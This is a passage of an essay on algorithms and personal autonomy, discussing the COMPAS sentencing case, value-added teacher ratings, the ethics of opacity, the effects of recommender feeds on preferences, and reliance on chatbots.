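Whether people could endorse a system depends mainly on four features. One is reliability, meaning consistent accuracy. Teachers can accept dismissal for bad teaching, but not on the basis of a score that often mistakes good teaching for bad. Another is that the system judges people on things they are responsible for. Suppose two classes learn little, one because the teacher ignored the curriculum and the other because the classroom's air-conditioner is broken. An accurate measure of learning would give both teachers the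 same low score, but the one in the hot classroom could reasonably object. She might have raised her score by repairing the air-conditioner herself, but nobody should expect that of her.

These faults are more serious when the stakes are higher. Teachers might welcome an unreliable score that only they saw and used to reflect on their lessons, but reject the same score as grounds for firing them. Lastly, a system may burden some people more than others, either arbitrarily or in a way that adds to an existing disadvantage. Rubel and colleagues do not claim the list is complete. A system could do well on all four features and still be wrong for another reason, such as secrecy.

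### Eric Loomis's risk score

On 11 February 2013, Michael Vang fired a shotgun twice from a stolen car into a house in La Crosse, Wisconsin. He and Eric Loomis later crashed the car and ran, and police soon caught them. Loomis said he had joined Vang only after the shooting. He pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving the car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors dropped the three most serious charges, on the understanding that the judge could still consider them at sentencing.

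The judge ordered a background report, which included scores from COMPAS, a risk-assessment program made by Northpointe. COMPAS uses facts such as people's previous arrests, employment, housing and friends to estimate how likely they are to offend again, and displays the results as bars. Northpointe summarized how to read them as "big bars, bad—little bars, good". Loomis's scores were high for all three risks the program measured. The report included a warning against using the scores to decide how severe a sentence should be, but the prosecutor urged the judge to use them. The judge referred to them when sentencing Loomis to two consecutive prison terms.

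Loomis asked for a new sentence, and his case reached the Wisconsin Supreme Court. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the court considered whether using COMPAS at sentencing violates a defendant's right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair legal procedure. Loomis objected that Northpointe kept the COMPAS formula secret and that the formula took his sex into account.

The court ruled against Loomis in July 2016. Justice Ann Walsh Bradley's opinion in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) opens with a 2007 resolution in which a conference of chief justices supported sentencing practices that reduce reoffending. The court allowed the software to consider sex because this made its predictions more accurate, but it limited how judges may use the scores. According to Today's General Counsel's *Algorithms Can Be Used In Sentencing*, a score may help set the terms of probation but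 cannot justify a longer or shorter sentence, and Bradley called such tools "a poor fit" for deciding sentence length. Officials must also warn judges that the formula is proprietary and that some studies question how it classifies black offenders. Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* adds that Wisconsin had not tested the software on its own population.

Loomis then asked the US Supreme Court to hear his case, but it declined. Wisconsin's lawyers, Schimel and Tseytlin (2017), had framed the question in their *Brief in Opposition* as whether a court may consider a risk score without basing the sentence on it. This distinction is hard to maintain. The judge had no reason to look at the score unless it could change the sentence, and if it could, the sentence depended on it to that extent.

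Rubel and colleagues accept that Loomis may have lost nothing, since his record and the shooting might have earned him the same sentence. He is also white, so a bias against black defendants would not have counted against him. They still think the court wronged him, because COMPAS fails their test. Researchers connected with Northpointe found it accurate in about 68 per cent of cases, which is only moderate. Its questionnaire covers things no defendant controls, such as how old he was when his parents separated and whether a parent ever went to prison. The stakes were also much higher than in the use Northpointe intended, matching offenders with supervision and help. A defendant could more easily accept a flawed prediction that got him into drug treatment than one that kept him in prison.

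The unequal burden is harder to see. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly labelled black defendants high risk about twice as often as white ones. Northpointe replied that black and white defendants in the same risk category reoffended at the same rate. Both statements can be true, as a simplified example from Rubel and colleagues shows. Suppose a program rates 200 of 300 black defendants high risk, but only 50 of 150 white defendants. In both groups, 80 per cent of the high-risk defendants reoffend and 20 per cent of the low-risk ones do, so a rating means the same for everyone. But the program wrongly rates 40 of the 300 black defendants (13 per cent) high risk, compared with 10 of the 150 white defendants (7 per cent). The gap is wider among defendants who will not reoffend, where the program mislabels 40 of 120 black defendants (33 per cent) and 10 of 90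 white defendants (11 per cent).

Policing could cause such a difference. Suppose black and white people use illegal drugs equally often, but the police search black people more. The program would learn to predict arrests accurately, but its predictions would still reflect the unequal searches. *Safeguarding Autonomy* (Subías-Beltrán, Pujol and de Lecuona, 2025) points out that the real data have this weakness. Developers want to predict reoffending, but their data record rearrests and reconvictions, which include only crimes the police know about.

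Rubel and colleagues conclude that COMPAS fails the test because at least some black defendants could not reasonably endorse it, even though Loomis does not bear this burden himself. This is the least convincing part of their case that the court wronged him. COMPAS's unfairness to black defendants gave the court a reason not to use it on anyone, but Loomis's own complaint seems to rest on its moderate accuracy, the questions about his family and the prison term he faced.

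### Teachers and a secret formula

In 2012 Houston's school district began rating its teachers with EVAAS, a value-added model from the software company SAS. It predicts pupils' test results from their earlier ones and attributes any difference from the prediction to the teacher. Loewus (2017), in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores*, reports that the scores made up a significant part of teachers' evaluations and that teachers could lose their jobs over them. The district aimed to remove 85 per cent of the teachers whom EVAAS rated ineffective, and removed between 20 and 25 per cent of them in the first three years.

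SAS kept the formula secret, so teachers could not check their scores. The district also refused to correct mistakes, explaining that changing one teacher's data would mean paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which could change every other teacher's score.

Seven teachers and their union sued the school district. In the *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (US District Court for the Southern District of Texas, 2017), the judge saw nothing inherently objectionable in an employer's wish to measure performance. He held that the scores met the Constitution's weak requirement that a government measure be rationally related to a legitimate purpose. But he found that teachers had no meaningful way to check that their scores were correct, and he let their claim about unfair procedure go ahead. Rubel and colleagues describe this as a finding that the district had infringed the teachers'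 rights, which slightly overstates the ruling because it came before any trial. The two sides settled in October 2017. According to the union's press release (AFT, *Federal Suit Settlement*), the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores that they could not independently test or challenge.

The settlement addressed secrecy but not responsibility. A teacher who could check every step of the calculation might still find that her score depended on her pupils' home lives. According to the American Statistical Association, most studies find that teachers account for between 1 and 14 per cent of the variation in test scores. When Ohio used EVAAS, journalists found that average scores were two and a half times higher in districts with a median family income above $35,000 than in poorer ones.

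A case from Tennessee is even plainer. The state required value-added ratings for all teachers, and those whose subjects had no standardised test received their school's average score. Teresa Wagner taught physical education and Jennifer Braeuner taught art. Their classroom observations remained excellent, but in 2013–14 their schools' scores fell from the best possible to the worst. Wagner lost a bonus, though she could have done very little as a physical education teacher to raise her school's algebra results. Braeuner could not be considered for tenure. They sued and lost, because the court applied the same weak standard of rationality.

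Whether teachers could reasonably endorse a rating system also depends on the alternative. If head teachers judged their staff even less accurately, or favoured their friends, a teacher might reasonably prefer a mediocre formula. This is a better defence of EVAAS than of Tennessee's system, since the state already had observations of Wagner's own lessons.

### Is this about autonomy or fairness?

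A critic might say that the reasonable endorsement test only renames familiar faults, since unreliable scores are inaccurate and unequal burdens are unfair. Rubel and colleagues reply that fairness is better understood as the conclusion of an argument than as its starting point. A delicatessen that serves customers strictly in ticket order applies its rule equally, even to a customer who can't stand in line. Whether the rule is fair in substance depends on which moral reasons ought to count. Statistical measures of fairness can't settle this, because a program may be unable to satisfy all of them at once, as the dispute over COMPAS showed.

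This is a good reason not to start from fairness, but it doesn't show that we should start from autonomy. Scanlon meant his principle to cover what people owe one another in general. A driver who carelessly dents a parked car also violates it, but hardly affects the owner's autonomy.

Feinberg distinguishes autonomy as a right from autonomy as an actual condition. Wagner could run her life about as well after losing the bonus as before, so if Tennessee violated her autonomy, it did so by infringing her right to treatment that it could justify to her. Of the four features, responsibility is most closely connected to the actual condition. People can influence a decision through their own choices if it depends on what they do, but not if it depends on their parents' separation or on other teachers' algebra lessons.

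### Rules that people cannot plan around

People also can't plan to influence a decision if they don't know what it depends on. Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, argues that this damages autonomy even when the decision is accurate and fair. He calls a system opaque to someone to the extent that she is not in a position to grasp what causes its outcomes. On the account of causation he uses, a factor explains an outcome if changing that factor alone would change the outcome or its probability. If better references alone would have got an applicant the job, her references explain the rejection, and she knows what to improve.

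Vaassen imagines GOV-1, a program that selects candidates for all government jobs using a questionnaire. No committee or rival program chooses better candidates. Applicants can ask for a second opinion from another system, the government takes responsibility for mistakes, and the public trusts the program. But nobody knows how it weighs the answers, so a student who hopes for a government career can't tell whether to work for higher grades, study abroad or keep her post in the student union. She also can't judge how much of her family life or sitar practice she would have to give up for the career.

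Vaassen stipulates that GOV-1 is accurate and fair, so the damage to autonomy in this example cannot come from inaccuracy or unfairness. The damage also begins before GOV-1 decides anything, and it affects every student considering a government job, including those who never apply. How serious it is depends on their other options, so a secret formula at one small employer would hardly disrupt anyone's plans.

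Critics of demands for transparency point out that human decisions can be just as opaque, since nobody understands what happens in the brains of judges or committee members either. Vaassen accepts the comparison and applies the same standard to people and programs. An applicant needs to know which changes to her application would reliably change the result, but she doesn't need to understand the committee's neurons or the program's code. She may not be able to learn which changes matter from the committee's explanation. If its members unconsciously mark down foreign-sounding names, they may sincerely tell her that she lacks experience, and she may spend years gaining it without improving her chances. A program is sometimes easier to investigate, because testers can vary one answer at a time and record how the result changes. Vaassen's argument therefore gives no general reason to prefer human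 decision-makers.

A true explanation can also be useless. It would not help a rejected applicant to learn that her answers had activated node 64879508 in a neural network, or that she was rejected because she applied. Useful explanations have to fit people's circumstances. One borrower may find it easier to get a better-paid job than to move to another postcode, while another may find moving easier, so Vaassen thinks explanations should give people several realistic ways to change an outcome.

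A defendant who learns that COMPAS counted his parents' separation can't do anything about it. The information could still help him predict what will happen, just as someone who knows that a career is closed to her can at least stop preparing for it. But disclosing a factor doesn't justify using it. If Northpointe published its whole formula, defendants would still have reason to object to the questions about their parents.

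Rubel and colleagues offer another reason for giving people information. They distinguish practical agency (the ability to act on one's values) from cognitive agency (the ability to understand one's situation). A kind lie can be an affront to a person's cognitive agency even if she would have done the same thing had she known the truth.

Both kinds of agency are at stake in automated background checks. Catherine Taylor of Arkansas lost a job at the Red Cross because the screening company ChoicePoint confused her with a woman of the same name in Illinois who faced a drugs charge. ChoicePoint refused to correct the source of the error, but Taylor at least knew what she had to disprove. Carmen Arroyo wanted her son Mikhail, who could no longer walk or speak after an accident, to move into her apartment. The building's manager turned him down because a screening program called CrimSAFE flagged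 a disqualifying criminal record, although Mikhail had no convictions. The program did not give the date, nature or outcome of any charge, so neither Arroyo nor the manager knew what the accusation was, and she could not contest it.

Rubel and colleagues hold that people have a strong claim to information when a decision restricts an important part of their lives, purports to judge their own conduct, and may contain errors that they could correct or mitigate. This is a moral claim, whether or not the law recognises it, and other considerations can outweigh it.

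Vaassen describes several drawbacks of disclosing how a program makes decisions. If students learn that GOV-1 favours members of debating clubs, many will join without caring about debate, and membership will become a less reliable sign of ability. If the program favours graduates of expensive universities, publishing the fact will mainly help families who can afford the fees. Experts who must justify every decision to laypeople may abandon good reasons that only other experts can appreciate. These drawbacks support some limits on disclosure, but are easier to accept when people's careers or liberty are at stake than when the decision is trivial.

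### Judged by what other people did

Jain (2024), in *The threat to human autonomy in AI systems is a design problem*, makes a different objection to risk scores, which is that they are based on the behaviour of people with similar profiles and not strictly on the defendant's own actions and circumstances. Laitinen and Sahlgren quote a stronger version of this charge, that algorithmic decisions threaten people's personhood "by objectifying them". The idea is that a person, unlike a thing, can decide to act differently from others of her kind.

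Laitinen and Sahlgren, drawing on the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, reject the general objection that using group statistics fails to treat people as individuals. They argue that generalising about people is unavoidable and often morally acceptable. Decision-makers can use group statistics and still treat someone as an individual, as long as their information captures the morally relevant facts about her in enough detail for the decision.

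Ordinary human judgement also relies on generalisation, which supports this reply. A judge who expects a defendant with a steady job to stay out of trouble is relying on how people with steady jobs usually behave. Even a good reference is evidence only because people with good references usually do well. Someone who refused to generalise could not use any evidence about what a person will do.

This reply does not justify every system. Wagner received the same school-wide score as every other teacher in her building, and it contained almost no information about her own teaching. A more detailed measure would have answered her complaint, but some objections remain however detailed the information is. For example, Laitinen and Sahlgren argue that a democracy should let everyone vote even if it could predict exactly how each person would vote.

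Punishment may be another example, because some disagreements about risk scores are disagreements about what punishment is for. If a sentence should depend only on what an offender deserves for his crime, a forecast of his future behaviour is irrelevant, whether it comes from COMPAS or from a judge's intuition. The forecast becomes relevant if the sentence should also protect the public, and the remaining questions are about its quality and inputs.

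Jain also worries that judges will feel pressure to conform to a score. Subías-Beltrán and colleagues use the term "heteronomy dynamics" for situations in which a program's output rather than the user's own choice drives a decision. They are concerned with the user, who in a courtroom is the judge, but the defendant has at least as much to lose. If the judge simply follows the score, nothing the defendant says in court can make a difference.

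### "A cold, technical decision-maker"

Many people want the chance to make such a difference, according to *A cold, technical decision-maker* (Woodruff, Asare Anderson and colleagues, 2020). The researchers, mostly from Google and the market research firm Ipsos, held five three-hour workshops in November and December 2019, two in Germany and one each in Finland, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each workshop had twelve participants. After about an hour's introduction to AI, they split into groups of six and discussed imaginary cases involving stroke diagnosis, job applications, credit scores and law enforcement. In each case an organisation was choosing among three systems, and the main trade-off was between accuracy and some form of openness, such as explanations or a right of appeal.

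The study's participants generally thought that AI was fast and consistent but too rigid to weigh someone's character or bad luck. They associated unexplained decisions with a loss of control, and some called a credit-scoring system that gave no reasons "too authoritarian". Several imagined being among the 5 per cent of people whom a 95-per-cent-accurate system gets wrong. One German participant pointed out that three institutions may now apply three different standards, but if they all used the same system, someone could apply a thousand times and fail every time.

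Participants did not always want explanations. For a suspected stroke, they often cared more about speed and accuracy, and one said a good explanation would be little comfort to someone already in a coffin. Some saw no need for an explanation of a fine for running a red light. When participants wanted explanations, it was often so they could appeal or do better next time, which is close to Vaassen's reason for wanting them.

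Sixty people discussing imaginary systems can't show how common these views are, and the organisers steered them towards a choice between accuracy and explanation. The workshops also took place before most people had used a chatbot that could respond to a problem described in ordinary words, so fewer people may now believe that software can only apply fixed criteria.

The study's most useful contribution is the concept of negotiability, which Woodruff and colleagues use to mean the possibility of asking a decision-maker to go beyond the official criteria even when no one has made a mistake. An American participant described a child who falls out of a tree and leaves the family with huge medical bills. The parents' credit score may be correct under the scoring rules, but they would want to explain what happened to someone who could make an exception.

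Negotiability also has drawbacks. Another American participant described calling a credit card company at eleven o'clock and again at one, and getting different answers. That helps a customer who has time to call twice, but an official who can make exceptions for sympathetic people can also refuse them to people he dislikes. Organisations often automate decisions to prevent this. A customer who depends on an official's mood is still subject to someone else's will. Negotiability supports her self-government only if the official listens to her reasons and would make the same exception for anyone else who had them.

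## Do recommender systems follow people's preferences or replace them?

Recommender systems do both to some extent. They respond to people's behavior, which only partly matches what people want on reflection, and some experiments have found that they also shift users' opinions and the accounts users choose to follow. Unlike the software that scored Eric Loomis or Houston's teachers, a recommender leaves the decision to the person it affects, so it can damage her autonomy only through the wants she acts on or how she came to have them.

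### Ranking by predicted engagement

Large social media platforms mostly use engagement ranking, which orders posts by how likely a user is to react to them. Brown (2026) describes four stages of this process in *Recommended Selves*. The software first removes posts that break the platform's rules. From the remaining posts, which may number in the millions, it picks about 500 that could plausibly interest the user. It then scores each one, relying mostly on how the user and people with a similar history have behaved. Finally, it adjusts the order so that, for example, one person's posts don't fill the screen. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) report in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* that Twitter's scores in April 2023 combined predictions of ten kinds of engagement, including replying to a tweet and lingering on it for at least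 two minutes.

Suppose Ana uses a video app that shows one video at the top of the screen. It has shown her 100 videos of each of three kinds, and she clicked on 30 of the celebrity quarrels, 20 of the news reports and 10 of the guitar lessons. The app therefore predicts click rates of 30, 20 and 10 per cent and puts a quarrel at the top. If a friend asked her on a quiet afternoon what she would like to see there, she would rank guitar lessons first, news second and quarrels last, which is the reverse of the app's order even though all its predictions are accurate.

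Counting more than clicks does not necessarily help a recommender follow people's preferences. Brown quotes a simplified scoring formula in which a predicted like is worth 1 point, a comment 3 and a share 10. Suppose Ana has a 5 per cent chance of liking a quarrel, a 10 per cent chance of commenting on it and a 4 per cent chance of sharing it. The quarrel scores 0.05 + 0.30 + 0.40 = 0.75. A guitar lesson, with chances of 20, 2 and 1 per cent, scores 0.20 + 0.06 + 0.10 = 0.36. The quarrel therefore ranks higher, although Ana is four times as likely to like the lesson.

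The formula also adds points for expected viewing time and subtracts them for signs of poor quality, including 10 points times the probability that a post is clickbait. If the two videos were otherwise equal, but the software rated the quarrel 4 percentage points more likely to be clickbait, the quarrel would lose 0.40 points more than the lesson and rank below it. Platforms apply such penalties, so they do not rank by engagement alone. But the penalty reflects the company's idea of quality, which may differ from Ana's.

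The app then learns from her response. Over her next 100 visits it puts a quarrel video at the top every time, and she clicks on about 30, which confirms the prediction. Suppose she has since bought a guitar and would now click on half of all guitar lessons. The app has stopped showing her lessons, so it collects no evidence of this change. Designers can reduce the problem by sometimes showing videos with lower predicted scores and recording whether she clicks.

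Critics make three separate charges against recommender systems: that feeds serve people's first-order desires at the expense of their second-order preferences, narrow people's options until their preferences adapt, and manipulate people.

### First-order and second-order preferences

Brown argues that recommenders frustrate second-order preferences by design, because they learn from behaviour, and behaviour is poor evidence of what people want to want. He imagines someone who scrolls past one video and stops at another for twelve seconds. The recorded behaviour is the same whether the viewer enjoys such videos and wants more, thinks they waste time but found this one eye-catching, hated it, or stopped because a spouse started talking. The economist Amartya Sen argued in the 1970s that nobody can reliably infer preferences from choices without also using introspection and discussion.

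The charge is about personal autonomy. For Kant, clicking on a whim is heteronomous whatever the feed shows.

Some people use their phones more than they would like. Brown cites an experiment in which Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) let people set limits on their own screen time that they could not easily override. Without being paid to do so, 78 per cent set binding limits and kept using them into the final weeks. Offering these limits reduced screen time by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over 12 weeks. However, the result concerns how long people spend on their phones and does not show that ranking causes the overuse.

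In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected the top ten tweets from each person's engagement-ranked feed, along with the ten latest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. They valued the ranked tweets slightly more overall, by 0.06 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely answers vary, and researchers conventionally call an effect of 0.2 small.) But they valued the ranked political tweets less than the chronological ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. The ranked tweets also expressed more anger, by 0.47, and more hostility towards the other party, by 0.24. Yet Twitter's own tests had found that engagement ranking kept people on the site longer.

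This supports the charge on politics, but not the claim that engagement ranking generally gives people what they would rather not see, since participants slightly preferred the ranked tweets as a whole.

News feeds show a sharper conflict. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults arranged feeds according to their stated preferences. These feeds resembled an engagement-maximising feed less than randomly ordered feeds did, so shuffling the posts would have come closer to what the participants said they wanted than ranking them for engagement.

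*When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) reports a milder result from 698 users of personalised news. For 77 per cent of them, the category they clicked on most was one of their stated interests. Across all categories, the match between stated interests and clicks was only moderate, at 0.45 on a scale where 1 means identical proportions. But a reader who lists politics and science and then clicks on a football story may simply have left football off a short list of topics, rather than given in to temptation.

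Companies might reply that their data reveal people's tastes better than the people themselves can. *You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) tested a version of this claim on MovieLens, a site where members rate films. The site had asked members to predict their ratings of films they had not seen, and 277 members later rated 551 of those films. The members' predictions had a correlation of 0.69 with their eventual ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation was 0.34 for the site's own predictions and between 0.54 and 0.59 for stronger recommenders trained for the study. The recommenders did as well as the members or better on old films with many ratings. At predicting which of two films a member would prefer, members were right 72 per cent of the time and the trained recommenders 64 to 67 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant.

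The MovieLens result removes one excuse for not asking people what they want, but it also shows why companies seldom ask, since members ignored 98.8 per cent of the site's questions. It doesn't show that recommenders thwart second-order preferences, because a forecast of enjoyment is about a first-order preference. Ana might correctly predict that she will enjoy a quarrel and wish that she didn't enjoy it.

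How people are asked about their preferences matters too. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants preferred a feed built from an interview with them 48 per cent of the time and the baseline feed 29 per cent of the time. When they specified their preferences through a structured manual process, the figures were 33 and 28 per cent, which is no clear improvement. An interview may help people work out what they want.

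Following stated preferences also has a drawback. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the tweets by what participants said they wanted, the feeds became less angry and less partisan, but mostly because they contained fewer tweets from political opponents. The young adults' news feeds did not become one-sided in this way. If someone still prefers, after reflection, to hear only from her own side, a one-sided feed may be bad for her country's politics without making her less self-governing.

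### Narrowing what people want

The political theorist Jon Elster illustrates adaptive preferences with the fox in the fable, which can't reach some grapes and decides it doesn't want them. Critics fear that feeds gradually change people's preferences in the same way, by showing them less and less of what they don't click on until people no longer miss it.

A change in behaviour doesn't prove that a recommender has replaced someone's preferences. Ana will stop clicking on guitar lessons if the app stops offering them, but she may still want to learn. Her preference has adapted only if she comes to want this less. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment in which a platform ran a temporary campaign for a social good. Users behaved differently during the campaign, the recommender learned from their behaviour, and the platform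 remained more engaging after the campaign ended. This confirms that the feedback loop can make a brief change last, but it doesn't show whether users' tastes had changed or only what the feed offered them.

Recommendations can influence people's judgements more directly. Chen and colleagues cite experiments in which people who were shown a predicted rating gave ratings closer to it. A system that learns from those ratings therefore learns partly from its own predictions.

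The best evidence of a lasting change comes from Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In 2023, X (formerly Twitter) let users choose between a chronological feed and an algorithmic one. The researchers randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to one of the feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithmic one moved 0.12 standard deviations overall towards conservative positions on policy and current news. Afterwards, about 12 per cent of those who switched followed a conservative account, compared with 8 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching did not measurably change people's party loyalties or their hostility to the other party.

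Turning the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who were already using it. They kept following the accounts they had found, so they kept seeing those accounts' posts. A user can in principle leave the algorithmic feed at any time, but leaving does not restore the feed or the opinions she would have had without it. Part of the difference in effect, however, may be due to differences between the two groups of users. Only 24 per cent of participants had been using the chronological feed, which they had to select themselves, and Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that such users may differ in traits like their desire for control.

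This experiment shows that a feed can change preferences, but it is not a clear case of adaptive preferences. The algorithm reduced some options, showing posts from news organisations 58 per cent less often than the chronological feed did, but it also added posts from accounts that users did not follow. These users came across new accounts and chose to follow them, whereas the employee whose boss kept passing her over resigned herself to what was left. Christman's test depends on whether the users would feel alienated from their new opinions if they learned how a ranking formula had contributed to them, which the experiment did not examine. Some might not mind, as people don't when they realise that they picked up their politics from a college roommate.

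Recommendations can also broaden how a person sees herself. Brown describes Ellie House, a BBC journalist who realised she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines and Spotify offered her a playlist labelled "sapphic". She treated the recommendations as a reason to ask herself about her sexuality, and she answered the question herself.

The same process can mislead people who don't know why they are seeing something. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim whose feed is full of posts for conservative Muslim women, mainly because she lives in Whitechapel, a part of London with many Muslim residents. Farah doesn't know this, so she concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative and sees less of her conservative relatives to change that. Her second-order preference is her own, but she is acting on a false belief about herself that a one-line explanation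 could have prevented.

### Manipulation and hypernudges

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as covertly influencing people's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. They think manipulation damages autonomy because it leads people to act for ends they haven't chosen, or for reasons they don't recognise as their own. Brown repeats one of their examples, a leaked Facebook strategy document about detecting when young people feel anxious, stressed or useless. An advertiser who covertly used such a signal to sell diet pills to a teenager when she felt useless would be manipulating her under this definition.

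A nudge steers people by arranging their options without ruling any out, as when a canteen puts fruit at eye level. The legal scholar Karen Yeung coined the word "hypernudge" for a nudge that software personalises and keeps adjusting as it gathers data about the person. People in a canteen all see the same shelf and can discuss it, but a hypernudge arranges the options differently for each person and may have rearranged them by the next time she looks.

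Shoshana Zuboff, an American scholar of business and society, argues that companies which profit from predicting behaviour have a reason to shape it, since behaviour they have shaped is easier to predict. Zuboff (2020), in *The Definite Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, which reproduces the opening of her book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, describes an economic logic that subordinates the production of goods and services to "a new global architecture of behavioral modification". In an article for New Labor Forum, she attributes Google's success to its ability to predict what people will do. She can easily imagine digital technology without this business model. People whose conduct a company directs for its own revenue would be heteronomous in the most literal sense, because they would be living under a law that someone else made.

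Zuboff's argument shows that companies have a motive, but how far they succeed is an empirical question. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) tested how much the ranking of posts can change users' feelings towards the other political party. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American users of X agreed to install a browser extension that could reorder their feeds. For a week it showed some of them fewer posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, and others more. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw fewer such posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than a control group, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Across all groups, 74 per cent of participants noticed no impact on their experience of X.

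This result is relevant to the manipulation charge because it shows that a feed can alter people's feelings without their noticing. It meets only the part of the definition that requires covert influence, since the researchers did not target anyone's particular weaknesses.

Changing a feed for longer does not seem to produce a much larger effect. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), 9,386 people used Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 US election, with either the normal ranking or one of five alternatives that favoured constructive or informative posts. On average, the alternatives reduced hostility between parties by 0.03 standard deviations, including a fall of about 1.5 degrees in the gap between people's feelings about the two parties. Time on X rose by 0.32 minutes a day, while time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes and on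 Reddit by 0.20. Participants reported slightly more negative experiences on the platforms, and their well-being did not change.

These effects are far smaller than people who talk of behavioural modification suggest, although the extension worked only on desktop computers and could not change what other people posted. The experiment also raises a question about consent for anyone who wants platforms to adopt such rankings. The participants had agreed to take part in research, but a platform that reordered everyone's feed to make users kinder, without telling them, would also be influencing them covertly. The resulting attitudes would be no more the users' own because the platform meant well.

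Later studies cited by Milli and colleagues have weakened the case for critics' well-known claim that YouTube's recommendations led viewers step by step to extreme channels. In those studies, viewers often reached the channels through subscriptions and links from other sites.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's account may also cover too much. *Autonomy and Algorithms* (Rydenfelt, Lehtiniemi and colleagues, 2025) reports the objection that the account seems to count any influence on people's reflection as manipulative, even though everyone's reflection is influenced by something. One way to narrow the account is to ask whether the influence would still work if it were disclosed. A film recommendation still works when it is labelled "because you liked *Casablanca*", but the diet advertisement would probably fail if its label said the girl was seeing it because she seemed to feel useless.

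A company can also violate someone's right to autonomy without affecting their choice. Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, give the example of a website that aims a misleading campaign at users experienced enough to see through it. Small measured effects therefore don't excuse a company that tries to exploit people and fails.

### Open suggestions, word of mouth and overload

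Defenders of recommenders point out that an open suggestion leaves the choice intact, because Ana can scroll past the quarrel and search for a guitar lesson. This answers a complaint about freedom, but it is a weaker answer to a complaint about autonomy, which is about the wants she ends up acting on. Many people also stay with whatever a platform gives them first. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, 76 per cent of the participants were using the algorithmic feed, which was X's default.

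Another defence is that algorithmic influence differs from older kinds only in degree. Bonicalzi and colleagues ask whether recommendations might be just an online version of word of mouth. They also warn against imagining a self sealed off from outside influence, since psychologists have found that people's decisions depend heavily on their surroundings. This is a good reply to anyone who objects to all influence, but a large enough difference in degree can still matter, as Danaher came to think about software assistants. A friend who recommends a film can usually say why, and doesn't test a thousand versions of the recommendation to see which works best.

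Filtering can also free people's attention for things they care about more. Bonicalzi and colleagues note that people with limited time and memory may act on their own goals more easily once software removes irrelevant options. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues, in which personalised rankings substantially increased consumer surplus compared with a single bestseller list, though some consumers gained much more than others. Consumer surplus is the difference between what something is worth to buyers and what they pay for it. Economists usually infer it from people's choices, so the result is strong evidence that personalisation helps people get what they choose, but weaker evidence that it helps them get what they would choose on reflection.

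Whether personalisation helps or harms autonomy also depends on what autonomy means. Rydenfelt and colleagues distinguished freedom of choice, authenticity and responsiveness to reasons as senses of autonomy, and used them to analyse 11 interviews with editors and technologists in the Finnish news media. The interviewees described personalisation as both helping and hindering readers, sometimes in the same sense of autonomy. For example, a broad selection gives a reader more freedom of choice, but the software may also show her things that contradict the choices she has made. If autonomy means responding to good reasons, a news site could support it by showing her facts she needs but would never click on. An editor would then have to decide which facts she needs, a role close to that of Kant's guardians.

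Brown proposes giving users more control over recommendations and better explanations of them. Controls are the most direct answer to the charge about second-order preferences, because Ana could tell the app to put guitar lessons first regardless of what she clicks on. They help less when a feed has already shifted someone's opinions, since that person will set the controls to suit their current opinions.

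## Do people who rely on AI for decisions stop judging for themselves?

Some people who rely on AI for decisions stop judging for themselves, but this does not happen in most of the conversations researchers have examined. Unlike a recommender system, a chatbot responds only when prompted. People can ask it whether to leave a partner or believe a rumour, and it will usually give an answer they could adopt as their own.

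### Chatbots as Kant's guardians

*Movements Need the Critical Thinking That AI Destroys*, a 2026 essay from the socialist magazine Jacobin, applies Kant's *What Is Enlightenment?* to chatbots. Kant described people who let a book, a pastor or a physician judge for them. A chatbot can fill all three roles at any hour, and it is more likely than the pastor to tell users they are right. The essay's main concern is political. People begin to oppose the conditions they live under because their own experience clashes with them. A chatbot has no experience, only statistical patterns in what others have written, so people who ask it to put their discontent into words may get the prevailing view back.

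The philosopher Claudia Paganini makes a similar complaint in *KI* (2026), an interview with a German website. She thinks AI leads people into a "quasi" self-chosen *Unmündigkeit*, Kant's word for minority. As in Kant, it is unclear whom to blame, since users choose this state but someone else leads them into it.

Sasha Mudd, a philosopher in Chile, offers one explanation of why people let AI decide for them. In a paper described in SmarterArticles' *The Output Standard* (2026), she criticises the habit of judging thought only by the quality of what it produces. By that standard, a student who hands in a good essay written by a chatbot has lost nothing. Kant would disagree, because he thought a patient who lets a physician choose his diet gives up something even if the diet is healthy.

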